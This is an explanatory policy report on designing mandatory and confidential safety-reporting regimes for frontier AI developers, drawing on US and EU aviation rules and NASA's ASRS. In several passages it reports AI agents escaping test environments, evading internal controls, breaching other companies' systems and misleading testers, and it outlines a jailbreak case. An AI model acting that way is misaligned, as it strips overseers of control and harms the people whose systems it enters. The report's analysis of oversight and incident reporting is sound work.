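# Mandatory safety reporting as a model for sharing AI developers' internal findings with public bodies

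## What a safety reporting regime is and what AI developers know that outsiders do not

A mandatory safety reporting regime is a set of legal rules that require companies in a hazardous business to tell a public body about certain accidents, near misses or test results, or face a penalty. Airlines, aircraft makers, drug companies, chemical firms and nuclear plant operators all work under such rules. Officials may use the reports to hold a careless company to account, or to work out why something failed and warn everyone else who runs the same equipment. These two uses conflict, for reasons discussed later in this report.

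Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn a great deal about their models that outsiders cannot see. They test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They watch what it does as an "agent", using software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision. They also use models in-house that they have not yet released to the public. Developers disclose some of this knowledge in documents they write themselves. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that US lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since July, when OpenAI said that its agents had slipped past internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Part of that debate is whether the law should require developers to share more of what they know, and with whom.

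### The parts of a reporting regime

A rule that only told companies to "report safety problems" would achieve little. The drafters must specify who reports, what event or discovery creates the duty to report (the trigger), how long the reporter has, and when that period starts. They must also decide which body receives the report, what that body does with it, what happens to a company that fails to report, and how confidentiality works (who may see the report and whether the reporter's name stays on it).

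Small choices in the design of reporting rules have large effects. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give an example from US data-breach law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from the duty to notify, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The choice of when a deadline starts matters too. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, which CNA summarises, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident only if it judges the incident material to investors, and it has four business days from that judgement, rather than from the break-in, to do so.

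Wei and Heim's framework describes reporting systems in general terms, along seven dimensions, so that people designing one for AI can see which choices they are making.

| Dimension | What the designer decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the reports are for | Learning from failures; accountability for harm |
| Actors | Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments, private databases |
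| Type of incident | What sort of harm is at stake | Safety; rights; security (an outsider attacks the system) |
| Level of risk materialisation | How close to harm things must come | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether the law compels a report | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone with the report; some trusted parties (confidential); only the reporter (anonymous) |
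| Post-reporting action | What the recipient does | Share with trusted parties; publish; audit; take regulatory action |

The table has no separate row for the reporting deadline. Wei and Heim address it briefly by suggesting a phased duty for severe AI incidents, in which the company sends a short notice soon after discovery and the details once it has investigated. They also distinguish reporting, sharing and disclosure. Reporting goes one way, from a company or person to a body with some responsibility for oversight. Sharing goes in several directions among many parties, and disclosure goes from one party to the public.

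The two researchers then studied nine American industries: nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They started with 22 candidates and kept those with well-documented systems that take reports from at least two kinds of party, which excluded cars and chemicals, among others. Because reporting was already established in all nine industries, they provide little evidence of how often new regimes fail to become established.

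Across the nine systems, certain design choices tend to occur together. Where the law requires reports, it is usually companies that must report serious harms, such as deaths, to a regulator. Systems designed for learning are more often voluntary, and more often protect the reporter and accept reports of events that hurt nobody. Few systems combine the two approaches, because a person who expects a fine has good reason not to describe his own mistake. Industries therefore run several systems side by side. They may also have separate systems for the same purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, keeps separate ones for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

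### Incidents, near misses and findings

Discussions of "AI incident reporting" often conflate three things that a drafter needs to separate. One is an internal safety finding, which is something a developer learns about a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour or its failed safeguards, whether or not harm followed. For example, a developer might build a sealed copy of a corporate network and tell an agent to break into it. If the agent succeeds, nothing has gone wrong, because it did what the testers asked inside the test network, but the developer now knows that its model can break into networks of that kind.

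Now suppose the agent comes across an open route from the sealed network to the internet, and an engineer closes it before the agent goes through. This is a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If the agent takes the route and enters a stranger's server, that is an incident. Both produce findings, but not every finding comes from a near miss or an incident.

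On 16 October 2026, the US government published its own definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It introduces the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute and imposes no duties on companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee them. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices. An event that falls short of this but carries a foreseeable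 or imminent risk of it is a control near-miss.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident can also occur without a hack or an attempted hack, as when an agent makes payments that nobody authorised.

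The word "uninstructed" in the federal definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for instance by planting hidden commands in a web page that the agent reads. It also excludes the successful test in the sealed network, because the testers asked for the break-in. A company could comply fully with the definition, reporting every escape and near escape, without ever disclosing that its newest model had become very good at breaking into computer systems.

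Wei and Heim's scheme has categories for that piece of knowledge. A hazard is a capability that enables a system to cause harm, and a situation is a hazard in an environment where it could cause that harm, such as a dangerous model on public release. Neither is an event, so neither counts as an incident. The difference matters in practice because victims and bystanders can notice harm, but a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone comes to light only through deliberate testing. Before a model's release, only the developer and anyone it gives access can do that testing.

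Near misses matter because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody has established that AI incidents follow the same proportions, but if they roughly do, a regime that requires reports only after injuries will miss most of the available evidence.

### What a frontier developer holds

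In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list the kinds of information developers hold and propose who should receive each. Details of training runs, such as the data and computing power used, would go only to governments. Information about risks and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that also contribute reports. The paper predates the current generation of agents, but its categories are still useful.

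Much of what the public knows about these matters comes from system cards, the documents developers publish when they release a model. These cards cover some kinds of findings more fully than others.

Public reporting covers dangerous-capability tests best. Developers usually publish summary results on whether a model can assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They seldom publish the full test questions, code or complete transcripts, sometimes with good reason, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge would itself teach readers about weapons. Kolt and colleagues wanted safety evaluation documents to include the underlying code and data.

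Developers also describe deceptive or out-of-scope behaviour in many recent cards, typically through a handful of episodes in which a model misled its testers or an agent strayed from its task. The developer chooses which episodes to include, and a reader cannot tell how many others there were or how hard anyone looked for them.

Cards cover failed safeguards less well. They often give a score for how well a model's filters withstand attack, but less often describe a particular failure, such as a monitor that missed an agent's actions or a network restriction that an engineer set up wrongly. They describe organisational failures even less often, though Kolt and colleagues' list of what they wanted reported included internal procedures that had not worked and procedures that a company had never adopted.

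AI developers rarely share agent logs, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions and reasoning text, outside the company except as excerpts. The logs are large and may contain customers' data or trade secrets. They may also be the only good evidence of what happened in an incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional network monitoring can miss an agent's unauthorised actions, and that investigators struggle to reproduce incidents because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

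Developers also have results from unreleased models. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model that the developer uses only in-house, or abandons during development, may never have one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the subjects on which outsiders lack information. No general federal law in the United States requires developers to disclose this information. According to CNA, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there was no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or sector-specific rule. California and the European Union have their own rules.

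### Regulators and research institutes

A regulator can make or enforce rules, demand documents and punish violations. A public research institute uses public money to study and test AI models. It usually has none of a regulator's powers and depends on developers' consent for much of what it sees.

Who receives a safety report affects what people are willing to say. In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, companies generally send mandatory reports to regulators, while bodies without regulatory authority run the systems meant for learning. These bodies may earn more trust because they cannot fine anyone. The US aviation regulator, for example, handed its confidential reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim add that regulators may prefer not to invite reports that would make their own supervision look poor.

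The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand a model or a document, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which is not a regulator either. Since October 2026, federal documents have called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the centre has experience running secure tests on frontier models and their safeguards. The October guidance asks but does not require companies to share information on control incidents and near-misses with the centre and a sister centre at the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident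 practices*. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also have institutes, none of which can fine a developer.

The EU AI Office is an exception to this pattern. It employs technical staff and evaluates models, but it is better thought of as a regulator because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models and can fine them.

Kolt and colleagues say that any government body receiving sensitive findings must be able to keep them secret, understand them, act on them, and do so impartially. A research institute may well understand the findings but be unable to act on them, because it has no legal authority of its own. A conventional regulator could easily have the authority but lack the expertise. A law might therefore send reports to a regulator and have an institute analyse them, or send them straight to the institute and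 give up on punishment.

The recipient of a report has only the developer's word unless it can examine the model or the developer's records itself. Model access, meaning what an outsider may do with a model, comes in degrees. At the lowest level, an outsider can send prompts to the public version, as any customer can. With more access, the outsider may test a version with its safety filters switched off, or read the reasoning traces in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The deepest access covers the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training records and the internal logs. Greater access allows more checking but exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

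People who accept most of this description still disagree about the remedy. Advocates of the aviation model want a law that requires developers to report defined events by a deadline, with penalties for failing to do so. Supporters of confidential reporting reply that people will describe their own mistakes only to someone who has promised not to punish them. Others think waiting for an incident is too late, and want developers to report dangerous test results even when nothing has gone wrong. A fourth group has little trust in reports that nobody can check and would rather give public institutes access to the models. Opponents of compulsory sharing warn that it would expose sensitive secrets to more people, and that a company required to report whatever it finds may look less hard for problems.

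## The case for compulsory reporting on the aviation model

Advocates of the aviation model have a large body of law to copy. Aviation law places separate duties to report safety problems on the airline, the company that built the aircraft and, in Europe, the individual pilot or mechanic, and a single fault can require several of them to report. Much of the argument for extending the model to AI depends on this overlap.

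### Who must report what

The United States has three main rules. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, a rule known as Part 830 and published online in the government's eCFR, applies to the operator of an aircraft, which for a passenger flight is the airline. The operator must "immediately" notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of any event on a list of serious incidents. An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The rule also defines these terms. An injury is serious, for example, if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital.

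The listed incidents need not have hurt anyone. They include a malfunction or failure of the flight control system, an in-flight fire, a pilot too ill to do the job, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on the wrong runway. The operator must file a full report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the evidence, including flight and voice recordings, maintenance records and internal memoranda.

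The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a rule, 21.3, that requires companies holding the official approval for a design or part to report any failure, malfunction or defect that they determine has caused one of 13 listed occurrences, such as an engine failure or a control fault that interferes with normal flying. They must also report a defect that has got past their quality checks and could cause one of those occurrences, even if every aircraft with the part has flown normally so far. A defect of this second kind is close to an AI developer's internal safety finding.

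The manufacturer has 24 hours to report an event after determining that it must be reported. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, a short guide for these companies, explains that the company first collects and investigates events, then decides whether it needs to report them. A company that investigates slowly therefore gets a later deadline, and one that never reaches a conclusion has no deadline. Boeing's disclosure failures over the 737 MAX are the best-known example of the danger of relying on a manufacturer's own judgement.

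Airlines must also report defects under the FAA's *Service difficulty reports*, rule 121.703. The rule lists 17 kinds of defect, among them cracked structures, false fire warnings and faulty emergency exits, and also covers any other defect that the airline believes has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. Reports cover 24-hour periods starting at 9 a.m., and the airline has 96 hours after each period ends to send them. It may not withhold a report because some information is missing.

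EU Regulation 376/2014 places the first duty to report on individuals. Captains, air traffic staff, ground handlers and those who design, build or maintain aircraft must report certain occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the occurrence to inform the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. It must also analyse what happened. Any preliminary results are due within 30 days of the individual's report, and final results, where required, are due in principle within three months.

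*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the reportable occurrences in detail. They range from the dramatic, such as a loss of control, to the routine, such as any rejected take-off. The entry on design is the broadest, covering any defect in an approved product that "has resulted in or may result in an unsafe condition."

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
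|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accident and incident notice (49 CFR Part 830) | Operator | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately; full report within 10 days of an accident | NTSB | None in the rule itself |
| US manufacturer's defect report (14 CFR 21.3) | Holder of the design or part approval | A defect that caused a listed occurrence, or an undetected one that could | 24 hours after the company's determination | FAA | None in the rule itself for a missed report; a false one can cost the company its approval |
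| US service difficulty report (14 CFR 121.703) | Airline | One of 17 listed defects, or another that the airline thinks may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the 24-hour reporting period ends | FAA | None in the rule itself |
| EU individual report (Regulation 376/2014) | Captain, mechanic, designer, controller and others | An occurrence on the 2015/1018 list that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Employer or, failing that, the state or EASA | Penalties, and loss of legal protection, for deliberate silence |
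| EU organisation report (same regulation) | Employer | The same occurrence | 72 hours after becoming aware | National authority or EASA | Penalties for failing to share information |
| EU analysis report (same regulation) | Employer | Follow-up to the occurrence | 30 days for preliminary results; in principle three months for final ones | National authority or EASA | Penalties for failing to analyse or to act |

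The American rules set no fine for a missed report, because the power to punish comes from the wider aviation statutes. The European entries in the last column come from the regulation's preamble, and the member states impose the penalties. A drafter who copied only the reporting rules would therefore leave out the penalties, which are part of what makes reporting compulsory.

### One fault, from the landing to the repair

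Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Monday, the crew of an airliner on final approach find that the ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that make the aircraft bank, have jammed. The crew follow an emergency procedure and land safely. Nobody is injured and there is no damage beyond the fault itself, so the law classes the event as an incident, not an accident.

If the airline is American, it contacts the NTSB that evening, because a flight control malfunction is on the list. It gives the aircraft's registration marks, the captain's name, the time and place, and whatever it knows about the fault. It must keep the recordings and the maintenance records. It doesn't have to file a ten-day report unless the NTSB requests one.

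The airline must also send the FAA a service difficulty report. The list of 17 reportable defects does not name jammed ailerons, but it does include a system fault that makes the crew take emergency action. The reporting period that includes the landing ends at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the report is due 96 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Saturday. Reports due on a Saturday can be submitted the following Monday, so the airline has about a week. If its mechanics have not found the cause by then, it sends the information it has and adds the rest later.

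On Wednesday the mechanics remove the seized actuator, the device that moves the aileron, and send it back to the manufacturer. Engineers take it apart, and by three o'clock on Thursday of the following week they know why it seized. The manufacturer does not have to report the jammed aileron again, because rule 21.3 exempts failures that someone else has already reported to the FAA or the NTSB.

That excuse covers only failures that have already happened. If the engineers conclude that a machining error affected the whole batch and could jam the controls of other aircraft, the manufacturer must report the defect by three o'clock on Friday. Nothing has gone wrong on those other aircraft, and the company may be the only one that knows about the risk.

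At a European airline, the captain has the first duty to report and must tell the airline by six on Thursday evening. The mechanic who finds the seized actuator on Wednesday has a separate 72 hours to report it. If the captain uses all the time allowed and the airline has heard from no one else, the airline must tell the national authority by six on Sunday evening. The process at the manufacturer is similar. The engineer who recognises the defect must personally report it, and the company then informs EASA if EASA approved the company.

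The authority has 30 days to enter the airline's report in a central European database and two months to send any later update, according to EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* The airline's preliminary analysis is due 30 days after the captain's report. The captain only has to report that the ailerons jammed, and the airline has up to three months to explain why, so the deadlines get longer as the work gets harder.

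Once a defect has been reported, the FAA still has to get it fixed in other aircraft. It does this with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every aircraft with that defect. Under Rule 21.3, when an accident investigation or a service difficulty report shows that a product is unsafe because of a design or manufacturing defect, the manufacturer must, if the FAA asks, report the results of its own investigation and the correction it proposes. If aircraft already in service need the correction, the manufacturer must also send the data the FAA needs to write the directive.

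The FAA then issues the directive, which specifies the affected products, the work required and the time allowed. Everyone who operates an affected aircraft must comply, so an airline whose ailerons have always worked has to replace its actuators because of one landing by another operator.

### Why the investigator is not the regulator

The American airline in this example had to tell two federal bodies about the same fault. The NTSB investigates major accidents and has access to flight logs, maintenance records and staff, but it cannot make rules. The FAA makes the rules and enforces them.

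One reason for the split is to encourage candour. Under the EU's regulation, which has the same aim, the sole objective of occurrence reporting is to prevent accidents, "and not to attribute blame or liability". The regulation also protects honest reporters under the principle of just culture. The other reason is that the regulator may have contributed to the problem. The FAA approved the design of the jammed aileron. If its own staff investigated, they might have to conclude that their colleagues had missed something, which an outside investigator can say more easily.

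The drawback of this arrangement is that the investigator depends on someone else to act. After the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, the FAA, rather than the investigator, raised the minimum flying experience for co-pilots to 1,500 hours.

In aviation, however, defect reports and service difficulty reports go straight to the FAA, and European airlines report to an authority with regulatory powers. Only the investigation of accidents and serious incidents is separate from the regulator. This matters for proposals to have AI developers report to a public research institute. The UK AI Security Institute, which works by consent, might do the technical work of an NTSB, but Britain has no equivalent of the FAA that could turn its conclusions into an order binding every frontier developer.

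### The argument for copying it

Proposals to bring this model to AI have become more demanding over the past few years. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published Shaffer Shane's proposal for the UK, *AI incident reporting*. It starts by contrasting AI with industries such as aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate incidents. By his count, news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. That count includes only events that journalists could find out about, so it leaves out whatever happened inside a developer's offices.

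*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the same year, proposed a way to obtain that inside knowledge. Kolt and colleagues wanted reporting to make developers and officials aware of new risks, push companies towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to write sensible rules. They wanted reports to cover near misses as well as actual harm. They also thought that compulsory reporting of safety test results could discourage a developer from neglecting safety to move faster, since others would see the results.

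At the time, the US government did require some of this. An executive order from President Biden made developers report the results of adversarial tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Kolt and colleagues' framework relied on reciprocity, so only developers that contributed safety information would receive it from the others. This gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. In aviation, by contrast, an airworthiness directive for an urgent defect applies to every operator of the aircraft, including those that have never reported anything, because an unsafe aircraft endangers its passengers whether or not its owner has cooperated.

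Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much more complete regime. It would be compulsory in the United States and limited to the gravest threats: attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", an argument that the model does not pose these threats, broken down into specific claims with evidence for each. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to change its safety procedures.

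Ortega gives the example of a developer that has claimed its model's safeguards hold up against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round them. The developer then discovers that someone has used the model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid, apparently hoping to bring the grid down. The claim no longer holds, so the developer has an incident to report, and it calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days later it starts an investigation, obtains the attacker's prompts and the model's reasoning text, and finds the jailbreak that defeated the filter. It then requires developers to test their models against similar attacks before release. This requirement is roughly equivalent to the airworthiness directive for the actuator, because it makes all developers act on one company's failure.

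He borrows from several industries besides aviation, and one of his nuclear examples is particularly apt. In 2024 an American plant notified its regulator that a secondary containment building, which helps to hold in radiation if the reactor core melts, had been out of action for eight hours. There was no sign that the core would melt, but the operator had to report the failed safeguard whether or not it had been needed. The equivalent at a frontier developer might be a monitoring system that was switched off for a night in which the agents did nothing wrong.

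Ortega's justification for the comparison is less convincing. He puts AI, nuclear power, aviation and some biological research in one class because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people in a short time. His main example from aviation is the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the rules on jammed ailerons exist to prevent accidents and had little to do with stopping hijackers. The worst accident he cites, the 1977 Tenerife collision, killed 583 people. Similar stakes would support strong regulation of AI, but not necessarily this kind, because they do not by themselves show that failures will be equally easy to notice, describe and report.

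His proposal also departs from the aviation model by letting one agency both investigate and order changes. This arrangement, which the US nuclear regulator uses, is quicker, but a developer would be explaining its mistakes to the agency that decides the consequences.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, could draw on events that were still hypothetical in earlier proposals. By then AI agents had broken out of testing environments and entered other companies' systems, and had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although several jurisdictions already required incident reports, the public learned of these events from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents had breached, and voluntary announcements by AI firms.

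GovAI uses the Hugging Face breach to show what compulsory reporting currently misses. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. GovAI thinks the voluntary investigations that followed some of these incidents produced useful lessons but were too narrow to answer several important questions.

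GovAI's seven recommendations correspond closely to parts of the aviation system. Regulators would receive reports of near misses, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. The law would specify what data a developer must preserve, as Part 830 does for flight recordings. Developers would have to plan fixes, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would reach the rest of the industry. GovAI also wants trial schemes that give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

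It also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions back to the agent. Identification is rarely a problem in aviation, where an airline's first notice begins with the aircraft's type, nationality and registration marks. But a server's owner who finds an intruder may not know that it is an AI agent, let alone which company's.

The remaining recommendation would extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This is the largest difference from Ortega's scheme, which covers only publicly released models. He accepts, though, that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. In March 2025 he judged that public systems did not appear very dangerous, so a rule tied to public release may have looked sufficient. The incidents that prompted GovAI's brief included break-ins by agents still being tested, which a law that applied only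 after public release would have missed.

An economic argument for making any such scheme compulsory is that voluntary disclosure puts candid developers at a disadvantage. A developer that publishes an embarrassing failure suffers all the bad press, delays and lost customers itself, while competitors get much of the benefit because they can avoid the same mistake. A candid company may also look less safe than a secretive one. Requiring every developer to report reduces this disadvantage. The argument holds even if language models are nothing like aeroplanes, but it depends on the authority being able to tell when a company has failed to report.

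### Clear lists and several witnesses

Aviation is well placed to meet that requirement, which is the strongest argument for copying it. Many of its reporting triggers are physical events with numerical thresholds, such as more than half of the cockpit displays going blank. A mechanic who finds a cracked part can tell that somebody has to report it without knowing any theory of aviation risk, and an airline will find it hard to argue afterwards that an engine fire was a matter of interpretation.

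Several parties also learn of the same event. Two pilots, the mechanics, the airline and the manufacturer all knew about the jammed aileron, and the control tower probably did too. If the manufacturer reports the defect and the airline doesn't, the FAA can ask why. The rules account for this overlap by excusing a manufacturer from reporting a failure that someone else has already reported.

Bird-strike reports give some idea of what extra reporters add. In research that Wei and Heim cite, an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. Because the US has largely left bird-strike reporting voluntary, these figures support having many reporters but not making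 reporting compulsory. They also don't show how far companies comply when the law requires them to report.

Some AI incidents would fit this pattern well. When an agent enters another company's network, that company has its own logs and its own reasons to complain, and a cloud provider or customer might have records too. A law could place separate duties on all of them, as aviation does, and the developer would then have to consider that someone else might report first. An agent leaving its test environment is also a fairly definite event, which a list of reportable events could describe about as clearly as an in-flight fire.

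### No agreed list, and one company with the evidence

Most of what can go wrong with a model is harder to list. Wei and Heim found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI "incident". The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident, but the definition depends on whether an agent's actions were "significant", and a company that would rather not report could decide that they weren't.

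Ortega recognises this problem and criticises an OECD definition that covers events which "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An engineer on duty at night may not know what is plausible if the event concerns, say, a water treatment plant. Under Ortega's own trigger, the developer does much of the thinking earlier and in calmer conditions, when it writes its national security case. But the developer also decides what to claim, and the fewer claims it makes, the fewer events can weaken them. Ortega suggests that a government body should review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. He doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and applying a broad one such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" requires much of the judgement he wanted to remove.

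Applying aviation's lists also takes judgement. The manufacturer reports what it "determines" to be a defect, and the airline reports anything dangerous "in its opinion". The FAA's *Order 8010.2A* encourages airlines to form such opinions through their safety management systems, which are their formal procedures for identifying and controlling hazards. These catch-all clauses work fairly well because they accompany a long list of specific failures, which gives everyone a sense of what counts. An AI law that began with the catch-all would have no such examples.

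Regulators built up the aviation lists over decades of amendments. The NTSB's final rule of January 2010, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010), added new incidents to Part 830. Other changes have been abandoned. The FAA's *Service Difficulty Reports* (2005) withdrew amendments to the agency's reporting requirements that it had published in September 2000 and then delayed for five years. Airliners stay in service for a long time, so an old list remains useful, but an AI list that took five years to revise would describe models that hardly anyone still used. An AI regulator would probably need the power to amend its list quickly, which would give companies less certainty about what they must report.

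The problem of evidence seems harder to solve. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers is in effect the designer, the manufacturer, the airline and the mechanic. If the agent does something alarming without touching an outside system, the developer employs every witness and owns every log. No one else will file a report that could contradict the developer's account or reveal that it never filed one. Aviation rules excuse manufacturers from reporting a fault that someone else has already reported, but that exemption would almost never apply here.

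The EU's practice of placing reporting duties on individuals might help a little here. The engineer who ran the test and the colleague who monitored it could each have a legal duty to report, with personal penalties for deliberate silence, so one company would have several reporters. But they would still report through their employer first, and they would be describing evidence that only their employer holds.

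An investigator also gets less from the evidence in AI than in aviation. The seized actuator is a physical object, so the NTSB can send it to another laboratory, whose engineers can measure the machining error without taking the manufacturer's word for it. Ortega would give his agency extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings, but he concedes that no current tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. He also leaves aside whether the agency would have enough technical skill. Any investigation would depend on the developer having kept the right version of the model and the right logs. A developer can overwrite a log in the ordinary course of business before anyone outside knows there is something to investigate, so GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve.

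## The case for confidential reporting without punishment

A law can punish a company for hiding a problem only if officials discover it, but supporters of confidential reporting point out that many problems would never be discovered that way. When a tired crew sets the wrong altitude and corrects it in time, the two pilots may be the only people who know, and a penalty for silence means little to them because nobody will catch them. They are more likely to report the mistake if they know they will not lose their licences for it. Reports should therefore go to a neutral body that cannot punish anyone, and the law should protect the reporter from punishment by other bodies.

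In a 1966 speech in Madrid, Bobbie Allen, who ran the safety bureau of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, argued for confidential reporting without punishment. He said that fear of lawsuits, new regulation and punishment kept a mass of incident information from reaching the government, and he called that information a "sleeping giant". He proposed feeding the reports into a computer and removing anything that could identify the people involved. The United States set up such a system ten years later, after a crash that better sharing of an earlier report might have prevented.

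### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared a TWA Boeing 727 for its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, when it was still about 44 nautical miles away. The crew's chart gave 1,800 feet as the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach, and they thought the clearance allowed them to descend to it immediately. The captain noticed a higher minimum elsewhere on the chart but concluded that the clearance overrode it. Controllers, however, expected pilots to keep themselves clear of high ground. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

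Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently started an internal programme that encouraged pilots to report such incidents. The crew reported theirs, and United warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots did not hear about it because there was no system for passing warnings between airlines.

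United's programme got two pilots to describe an error that could have ended their careers, but it didn't share the information with other airlines, whose crews flying into Dulles would have found it just as useful.

The FAA started a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised limited immunity to those who used it. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. That August, NASA, the space and aeronautics research agency, agreed to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

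### What happens to an ASRS report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes a safety report he filed himself. He was flying a small aircraft in California when another radio call drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control. The controller had told him to "remain clear" of a busy block of airspace, but he thought he was "cleared" to enter it and flew through the corner. No harm resulted, but two pilots talking at once could cause the same confusion in worse conditions.

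A pilot in his position fills in a form for NASA and puts his name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read the account and may phone him for more detail. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back to him, and keep no record of his identity. They also remove or blur details that would identify him, such as his employer's name. The edited account goes into a database that anyone can search.

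If the analysts see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can deal with it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, though NASA can't order any of them to act. NASA also publishes a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, so that student pilots, who have no airline to keep them informed, can learn from the same reported mistakes as airline captains.

Suppose the FAA has meanwhile seen the intrusion on radar and opened a case. NASA will not hand over the pilot's report, and the FAA cannot use it as evidence, but the FAA may formally find from its own radar data that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot then produces the stamped strip. If he filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it, the FAA records the violation but does not fine him or suspend his licence.

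The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and does not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years can still report but cannot claim the waiver. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the NTSB, with the reporter's name still attached.

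The scheme has collected more than a million reports without exposing any reporter's identity, according to TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents. Because people choose whether to file, the reports give a minimum count of each type of error but do not show how common it is. Between January 1988 and December 1994, for example, ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, so there were at least that many overshoots. NASA points out that a minimum is often enough for officials to know that a problem needs attention.

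NASA does not verify each report as an accident investigator would. It can call the pilot once, and after it returns the identification strip it has no way to find him again. This matters little when a report describes a confusing chart, since any expert can look at the chart, but it would matter much more if the report described the behaviour of an AI model that only one company could run.

### Just culture

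The ASRS exceptions reflect a wider principle called just culture, which the EU has written into Regulation 376/2014. Under this principle, people should not be punished for honest mistakes that someone with their training and experience might make, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable.

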